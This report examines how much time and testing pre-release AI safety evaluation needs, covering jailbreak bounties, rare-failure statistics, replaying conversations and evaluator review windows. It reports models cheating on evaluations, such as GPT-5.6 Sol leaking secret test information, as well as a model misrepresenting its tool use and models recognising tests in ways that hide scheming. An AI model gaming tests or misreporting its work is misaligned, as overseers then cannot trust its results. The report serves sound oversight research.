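The table lists the results for which effort was reported in hours, attempts or both. Hours to a first finding are the hours spent by the finder, except in the public challenge, where only the day is available. For Cunningham and colleagues' four systems, "serious" follows their standard.

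| Target | Testers | Effort | First serious finding | Total findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early classifiers, bounty | 183 | about 4,720 hours | no date given | 9 reports with more than six of ten answers; no universal jailbreak |
| Classifiers, public challenge | 339 | about 3,700 hours; over 300,000 chats | day 6 | 4 people passed all levels; 1 universal jailbreak |
| 2025-style classifiers | bounty participants | 695,000 attempts | under 30 hours | 13 serious, 4 of them answering everything |
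| Classifiers that see question and answer together | bounty participants | 226,000 attempts | under 30 hours | 2 serious, 1 of them answering everything |
| Two-stage classifiers | bounty participants | 569,000 attempts | under 30 hours | 5 serious, none answering everything |
| Final version | bounty participants | about 1,736 hours; 198,000 attempts | 30 hours | 1 serious, not answering everything |
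| 22 models as agents | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | no date given | over 62,000 successes |
| Leading system, biological misuse | AISI | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | universal jailbreak |
| Leading system six months later | AISI | over 7 hours | over 7 hours | universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | AISI | 6 hours | 6 hours | universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5, cyberattacks | AISI | a few hours, then about 2 days | a few hours | partial jailbreak; testing unfinished at release |

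The agents look a lot like the internal networks in Rapid7's surveys, where testers nearly always found a way in. A one-week review is long enough to show that such a target is weak, but it won't find every flaw.

Successes in the public challenge came late, whereas reports to the HackerOne bounties peaked within weeks and then declined. Much of the difference probably comes from what the organisers counted. HackerOne's programmes paid for individual flaws, including easy ones, while participants in the challenge had to pass eight levels to count as successful. All 339 participants passed the first level, but only 4 passed the last. If Anthropic had counted first-level passes as findings, it might have seen the usual early peak.

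The same thing could happen in a pre-deployment assessment. Testers may find fewer minor jailbreaks as they run out of easy ones, even while they are getting closer to a universal jailbreak. A manager who watches only the number of new findings per day would then stop the testing too early. Jonsson and Olovsson's student attackers went through a similar learning phase, in which they made progress but achieved few breaches.

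Detection rates also vary within a single test, as they do for software flaws. In Anthropic's original bounty, only four reports contained an answer to the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. Ten slightly easier questions could therefore have changed the headline result, even with the same model and testers.

### Totals without dates

Drawing a discovery curve requires knowing how much work the testers had done by the time of each finding, but most of the published results give only totals. The public challenge comes closest. Nobody finished in the first five days and four people finished in the next two, but Anthropic gives the hours only for the whole week. The agent competition lasted a month and produced tens of thousands of successes, but its main results don't show how many came in each week.

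The units also differ. Participants in the public challenge held about 80 chats per hour of estimated effort. Those testing Anthropic's final version made about 114 attempts per hour, so some of them were presumably using scripts. Comparing that test with one in which an expert writes each prompt by hand would give very different results depending on whether effort is measured in hours or attempts.

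Readers need the dates of the findings, as well as the total, to judge whether testers should have stopped or continued. Anthropic's testers made 13 serious findings in 695,000 attempts on the oldest of the four systems. If ten of them came in the first 100,000 attempts, the testers were running out of ideas, and stopping was reasonable. If they came steadily, about one every 53,000 attempts, another month would probably have brought several more. Anthropic counted the attempts from its own records, so it could probably publish the dates without more testing.

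## Rare failures that a short test is unlikely to show

Red-teamers look for failures deliberately, but a released model also fails by chance in ordinary use, where it handles far more queries than in any assessment. Safety test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of released models at billions of queries a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) points out that at this scale, users will encounter failures that developers were very unlikely to see in testing.

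### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of queries, and testers try n independent queries drawn from the same mix that users will send. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). If testers see no failures, statisticians conventionally set the upper limit on p at the value that would give this result only a 5% chance. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn ≈ 2.996, so with 95% confidence p is at most about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

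After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion queries. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, calculated as 3 divided by the number of tests, and the true rate may be far lower. But even a failure that happens once in a million queries would occur about 1,000 times in a billion, and 10,000 tests would have only a 1% chance of showing it.

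| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion queries at that rate | Chance of having seen a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000 | 95% |

A team that runs 10,000 tests a week would need 300 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure, so an extra week or two of review makes almost no difference for failures this rare. More computing power allows much faster testing, but a person or program still has to grade every answer. The 300-week figure also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the team needs twice as many tests.

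### The same question, asked 10,000 times

Even a plainly harmful request may get a harmful answer only rarely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 such requests to five small open models, without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B when each request had few samples, but less safe once each had about 1,000.

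Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues got similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting mathematically for the difference. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside assessors rarely get.

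In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) extrapolated from 100 samples to predict how often attackers would succeed if they could try 1,000 times. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. For probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, it is hard even to tell whether an estimate is any good. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates and still works when the estimate is exactly zero.

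### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to get a warning out of tests in which nothing goes wrong. Each query has its own chance of producing the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A model might refuse two jailbreak attempts, one of which would work once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. A pass-or-fail test treats them alike. The forecast uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample to predict the highest one in a much larger set:

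1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the sample, say 1,000 queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what fraction of queries score at least that high. This is about 1 in 1,000 for the top query and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the fraction.
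5. Extend the line to the rarity of interest, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

On this scale, a straight line means every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same factor. Suppose the tenth-highest of the 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the highest has 10^−4, with the others exactly on the line between them. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. The forecast probability for the worst query is then 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000, and 6.5% among a million. Trying each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have elicited no failures.

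The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum tends towards one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which gives a straight line. Their theoretical argument for choosing it is loose, so the case for the method depends mostly on whether its forecasts are accurate.

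They tested it on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. Forecasts for up to 90,000 queries, based on 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were that close 86% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

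In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient or step. The forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average, though the larger sets had at most 10,000 queries. When no test query worked more than half the time but one in the larger set did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

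The method has had little testing at the scales that matter. Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their samples, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six. They expect the trend to continue, but checking would have required generating millions or billions of queries. They also drew the test and "deployment" queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not learn from failed attempts.

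Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real chatbot prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In a safety assessment, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate because it makes a model look safer than it is.

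The paper gives two main reasons why a forecast can come out too low. The line may curve upwards beyond the sample, or the sample may lack a rare kind of input. In a constructed example of the second case, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a sample of 891 usually contained at least one. The model's behaviour on ordinary prompts had little to do with how it handled the attacks, so fitting the line more carefully would not have helped.

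Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until its worst failures do fall on the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. An outside assessor can't use this method during a review because it changes the model being assessed. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

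Angell and colleagues addressed a different weakness, the reliance on one fixed sentence, by estimating the probability of any harmful answer. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were good, but the 70% portion was little more than twice the size of the 30% portion, and rewordings of the same requests probably appeared in both.

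### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a model already in use can test the next one on real user requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this by taking a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removing identifying details and cutting each one off after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. After release, the same grader checks real replies, so anyone with the data can see how accurate the test's predictions were.

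OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5. When the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least that factor, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that earlier models had handled badly, was correct in 7 of 13.

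Replay did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. It was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, about what chance would give. It did better in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where it was closer for 8 of 11. Developers most need to know about these large changes before release, although nobody can be sure beforehand which categories will have them. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were not purely pre-release, because Williams and colleagues improved the simulation after the model came out, though before they looked at the results.

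The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. Over a billion replies, that would mean 352,000 cases instead of the predicted 17,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

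Replay can also find misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case found in hindsight, and calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in the data.

Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 replies, this put the detection threshold at 0.0029%, nearly seven times the bound from the rule of three. A kind of misbehaviour just below the threshold could still occur 28,000 times in a billion replies. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

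#### Uses without a precedent

Old conversations contain only what people asked of old models. If users know that a model can't manage a week-long project, few will ask it to, so a replay of their conversations will include few such requests to test a newer model that can. In the discovery curve, failures that occur only with a new kind of use have a detection rate of zero.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited internal use of a model it had trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

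Even familiar agent tasks are difficult to replay, because the outcome depends on files, websites and other programs that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, and records of past tool responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When another model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Simulated tool responses can therefore look realistic, but the method doesn't supply tasks that nobody has tried yet.

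Outsiders cannot access OpenAI's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them, and Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, predictions from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for recent private data. This is accurate enough to be useful for ordinary chat. But for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents, such as misreporting finished work, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat has few such conversations, and much of the newer risk comes from agents.

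### When queries are not independent

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose 10,000 test prompts consist of 100 ideas, each worded in 100 ways. If the wording makes no difference, the testers have in effect run only 100 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%. Wording usually makes some difference. When Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, the chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it went from about 1 in a million to 19%. So the effective number of tests is probably between 100 and 10,000, but the testers can't easily tell where in that range it falls.

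Repeating one scenario has a similar limit. METR repeatedly ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in three scenarios that might tempt it to misbehave and saw no misbehavior, but those runs are hardly evidence of how it would behave in a fourth.

Some types of conversation are also much more common than others in real traffic. In Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat sample, 3% of the conversations contained only a greeting, so about 3,000 of the 100,000 tests revealed very little. If a failure happens only in a type that makes up 1 in 1,000 conversations, a random test of 10,000 includes about ten chances to see it. After release, thousands of people might have that type of conversation in the same week because of a news event or a new app.

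Users also adapt to the model's responses. Someone who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or try again. A prompt that works once in 10,000 tries has a 63% chance of working at least once for an attacker who sends it 10,000 times. A bound on the failure rate calculated from ordinary queries therefore doesn't apply to people who are trying to make the model fail.

Even without attackers, the rate of misbehaviour changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, it varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during that time.

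Finally, the model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of records from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones (5.1%), which is one of the best arguments for replay.

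OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, though a model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act on it. According to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The suppression might also have disturbed the model in other ways. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them, then only about 100 of 10,000 clean results are informative about how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on the failure rate is again 3%, and running more tests of the same recognisable kind would lower it very slowly.

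## How long evaluators get, and what a short review leaves undone

Most outside evaluators whose review windows are public had between three working days and three weeks with the model. In the table, the dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max come from METR's log, and the figures for the two September 2026 models come from METR's summaries. The rest come from miclchen's list, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. The last column leaves out weekends but not public holidays. SecureBio is a non-profit that tests models for biological risks.

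| Model and release | Evaluator | Reported window | Working days (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | mostly a single week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks | 15 |
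| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI, Apollo Research | less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | 9 until the draft |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |
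| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

Evaluators of the same model can get different amounts of time. CAISI had a week with Claude Opus 4.6, while AISI had three working days. OpenAI and METR give different lengths for one review of o3, but both may be right because 15 working days make three weeks.

METR's review time has varied by model. It had about 5 working days with GPT-4.5, 15 with GPT-5 six months later, and 10 with each of the two Claude models in September 2026. These are too few cases to show a trend in either direction.

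Undisclosed review periods may be quite different. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed developers about the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release. OpenAI reported between two and three weeks for GPT-5, which matches METR's account. Google DeepMind reported between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five for Grok 4. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI named its evaluators, so outsiders can't easily check the two longest periods. OpenAI's outside tests finished only after its own staff were widely using GPT-5, which shows that a review completed before public release can still come too late for risks from internal use.

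In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Some o3 testers had less than a week, according to the newspaper's sources, whereas GPT-4 testers had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

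The sources were anonymous, but the remark about GPT-4 is some of the most direct testimony that a short review can miss something serious. METR's longer window for o3 doesn't contradict the report, since different testers got different access. OpenAI's answer is reasonable for automated tests, but less convincing for tests that somebody has to invent after seeing how the model behaves, which is presumably how testers found the GPT-4 capabilities they discovered late.

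### Twenty business days on paper

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes an evaluation window of at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the same year, uses the same figure but only for "substantially novel systems", where it describes that much time as "often necessary".

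None of the windows in the table reaches the benchmark of 20 working days. GPT-5's is the closest, at about 15, and AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 are 15% of the benchmark. METR got its first GPT-5 checkpoint exactly 20 weekdays before the release but sent OpenAI preliminary results six days before it, so whether that review met the benchmark depends on whether the last week counts.

The shortfall doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules. Four of the reviews in the table predate the Code, and words like "most" and "often" leave room for exceptions. A developer could argue that a modest update to a familiar model needs less time, and METR did judge GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement. That argument is harder to make for Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic wrote in its system card that the model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which the next level of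 risk is easy to rule out.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code also requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators unless they have already shown the model to be comparably safe or can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. Signatories must give those evaluators adequate access, information, computing budgets and staff support.

In the US, pre-release review was still voluntary in 2026, and developers can also decline testing by a particular government. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. People familiar with the matter said the decision caused concern in the British government and at AISI. METR had ten business days to test the model, but it looked at the model's ability to do AI research, which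 is only part of what AISI normally covers.

The order of testing can matter as much as the total time. There was also a request in September 2026 that US agencies test new models before the UK institute does. If a developer set aside ten working days before a launch and CAISI used the first five, AISI would have at most five. It might also get a changed model if the developer had fixed something CAISI found. Testing in sequence lets the second team check those fixes, but in a short window both teams would probably find more by working at the same time.

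### Where the days go

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a time horizon. Staff first set up access to the model, which for an unreleased one means controlling who can see it and debugging unfamiliar behaviour in the connection. They then do elicitation on a small set of practice tasks, choosing a harness and fixing failures unrelated to the model's ability. They start the main tasks only after this, with six attempts at each and about 1,000 in all.

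Those attempts take about a day in theory, but in practice staff have to restart when the infrastructure breaks or some tasks turn out to be faulty. They then look for cheating and check that the model had enough tokens. Several people review the suspicious attempts and decide how to score them. METR says the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, so most of the time goes on work before and after the attempts.

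That is longer than several of the windows in the table, and it covers a single measurement. Records of tests after release also suggest that a measurement can take longer than these windows allow. METR added a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 to its public page 25 days after the model's launch, and one for Opus 4.6 after 15 days. METR may not have started work at launch, so these are upper limits on the working time, but AISI's review before launch was much shorter in both cases. When METR updated the page in May 2026, it also had no published time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Those models were already public, so METR was not limited by a review window, and it attributes the missing results to its own limited capacity.

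Changes to a checkpoint can quickly use up an evaluator's review time. SecureBio received two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 during its eight-day review, and METR received notice of a bug late in its Codex-Max review.

Repeating tests on a new checkpoint can change the results. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.6 did better on tests related to weapons, while others did better on hacking or working alone. It therefore based its capability assessment on the highest score any snapshot achieved. An outside evaluator who sees only one or two checkpoints can't do the same, and might get one that is relatively weak in the area being tested. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, come from an early snapshot.

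The developer's review also takes time at the end. Evaluators who want to influence a release have to finish some days before it, or the developer will have no time to act on their findings.

### Running and checking 16-hour tasks

METR considers its time horizon measurements unreliable above 16 hours because its suite has too few tasks that long. Tasks that take a person 16 hours are therefore among those evaluators of new models need most. The rough calculation below of what testing them involves uses assumed staffing and reading times, not METR's figures.

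Suppose an evaluator has 20 tasks that would each take a person 16 hours, and lets the model try each one six times, for 120 attempts. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If the model works four times as fast as a person, each attempt takes four hours. With 40 attempts running at once, all 120 take 12 hours.

People then need to check the results. In the Codex-Max evaluation, the automated monitor flagged 7% of attempts as possible cheating, which here would be about eight. If two reviewers each spend an hour on every flagged attempt, that takes 16 hours. If 60 attempts also fail, and somebody spends half an hour on each to see whether the model or the task was at fault, that adds 30 hours. Two people sharing the 46 hours would need about three working days. If the model cheated more and the monitor flagged 36 attempts, they would need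 more than six days.

A ten-day review might then look like this:

| Step | Working days |
|---|---|
| Setting up and debugging access | 1 |
| Elicitation on practice tasks | 2 |
| Running 120 attempts | 1 |
| Fixing faulty tasks and repeating attempts | 1 |
| Reading flagged and failed attempts | 3 |
| Analysis and a draft for the developer | 2 |

This plan has no slack. If the developer sends a new checkpoint on the morning of day six, the evaluators have five days left but need six, even if no task needs further repair. They need one day to rerun the attempts, three to read them and two to write up the results. More computers would save part of a day at most.

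More attempts at the same tasks wouldn't make the result much more precise either. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the 20 long tasks split the same way, and the model succeeds half the time on the mixed ones. With six attempts per task, the standard error of the overall success rate would be about 9.5 percentage points. Sixty attempts per task would reduce it only to 9.2, while using 80 tasks with six attempts each would reduce it to 4.8.

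New tasks have to be ready before the review begins, because someone has to time people doing them first. If three people each try all 20 tasks, at 16 hours per task, that takes 960 hours, or 24 weeks of full-time work for one person. Eighty tasks would take almost two years. The actual total would be higher, because METR averages only the successful attempts and some attempts fail.

Those human times are also a source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either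 direction. An evaluator can't reduce this kind of error by spending longer with the model, because it comes from measurements of people.

### What evaluators leave out

When time is short, evaluators seem to prioritize the main measurement and cut back on the work that would show how far to trust it. This is an inference from a few reports, since evaluators rarely publish what they had planned to do.

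METR's Codex-Max report is the most informative. METR completed its time horizon estimate and its check for cheating. It also looked for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose or tampering with the tests, but it checked the model's visible reasoning in only 81 transcripts, 11 of them from an early checkpoint. It found no such signs, but called the sample very limited and hopes to cover all its main attempts in future.

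The longest tasks got the fewest attempts. METR gave the model two software projects that METR thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and scored the results by hand. The final checkpoint got two attempts at each project and an early checkpoint got three. All ten attempts failed, though one made notable progress. Two failures are weak evidence that a model can't complete a project, because a model that succeeds a third of the time would fail twice in a row 44% of the time.

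METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI without verifying them. OpenAI said, for example, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that it had shared any technique known to raise performance drastically. A longer review would have left more time for questions, but METR would have needed access to OpenAI's internal records to check most of the answers.

Developers also leave work until after release. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published its sabotage risk report on the model five days later. The system card has a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure" and also lists changes made after further checking. On 17 February, Anthropic lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, from 53.1% to 53.0%, because a better detector had caught three more cases of cheating. On 6 March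 it made similar corrections to the scores on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. The larger correction was about a quarter of a percentage point.

A month of extra checking therefore made almost no difference to these scores, but removing the cheating in the Codex-Max evaluation cut the estimate by more than a quarter. The results probably differ because Anthropic had already removed most of the cheating before launch, and because a time horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks. A reviewer with one spare day should probably use it to read attempts at those tasks.

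In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi argued that outside testers need more than days, and objected that Claude was doing much of the work of evaluating Claude with little human supervision. The blogger would probably have been fine with releasing the model after proper testing, but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and, in the second part of the review, wrote that it was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5. It is reasonable to separate the decision from the process, because a hurried review can reach the right decision about a model that happens to be safe. A run of good outcomes therefore doesn't show that the reviews are long enough.

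### Apollo Research declines to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research got its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February, which left Apollo at most eight full working days with the second checkpoint. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its actual testing window was shorter than these dates suggest.

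Apollo looks for scheming, which a model might hide if it knows it is being tested. According to the system card, Apollo's preliminary tests showed no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was probably in a test. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take significant time to develop, and "decided to not provide any formal assessment".

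Apollo needed different experiments, because the model would have kept recognising the existing tests however long they ran. Apollo could hardly have designed the new experiments before seeing how this model reacted to the usual ones.

More time would probably have helped here, more clearly than in the next two cases, though it is hard to say how much. Twenty business days would have given Apollo at least 12 more working days, which might be enough to adapt existing scenarios but not to invent a new method. Deeper access might also have helped. In its own experiments, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, which an outsider who can only send the model messages cannot do.

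Apollo's decision not to publish its preliminary results as an assessment was more useful to readers than a thin report would have been. Such a report would have added another apparently clean result from a respected evaluator to the system card. Other evaluators may have been in the same position and published anyway, and readers couldn't tell.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had better access for its June 2026 review of GPT-5.6 Sol than for many earlier models. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version that METR calls "railfree", the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up its Codex harness. METR's report doesn't give the length of the review.

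The difficulty was cheating. METR detected it more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
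|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same change of rule had raised the estimate by only about 40%. Much of the difference probably comes from the curve that METR fits to the model's successes and failures. If a model appears to succeed at most of the longest tasks, the curve falls to 50% only at task lengths well beyond those in the suite. The estimate then depends on extrapolation, and a few changed scores can shift it a lot.

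Excluding the cheating doesn't solve the problem, because it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

With an extra week or two, METR could have closed the loopholes it had found, reworded the instructions and rerun the affected tasks. It believes that prompts and wording influence how often a model cheats, so these changes would probably have narrowed the gap between the three estimates. Rerunning the tasks unchanged would mostly have produced more cheating. Even with honest attempts, METR might not have been able to establish an upper limit, because the interval under its strictest rule runs from 5 to 40 hours and the task suite is unreliable above 16 hours.

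More time would have given METR a better estimate, but perhaps not a different conclusion. METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, and it based this mainly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A longer review would have let METR base that judgement more on its own tests and less on OpenAI's figures.

### Capabilities that outgrow the tests

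In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It evaluated models that were already public, so no launch date cut the evaluations short, which makes it a useful test of whether longer review windows would be enough.

Staff at METR had anticipated the problem for at least a year. In the Codex-Max report, they combined the best result that any model had achieved on each task into one hypothetical model to estimate the longest time horizon the suite could measure, which was about 10 hours, or 15.5 without the faulty tasks. METR enlarged the suite in January 2026 but reported that it still had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do (METR, 2026). According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by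 a METR staff member, the suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With only five of them left unsolved, the suite could measure little further improvement in the next model.

METR responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design evaluations of AI in one of the new tasks. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding, where a computer can check the answer.

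These tasks are informative but slow to grade. A computer can score a program in seconds, whereas a researcher has to read a proposed evaluation and decide whether it would work. Extra time helps because graders can score more attempts. It helps less with tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

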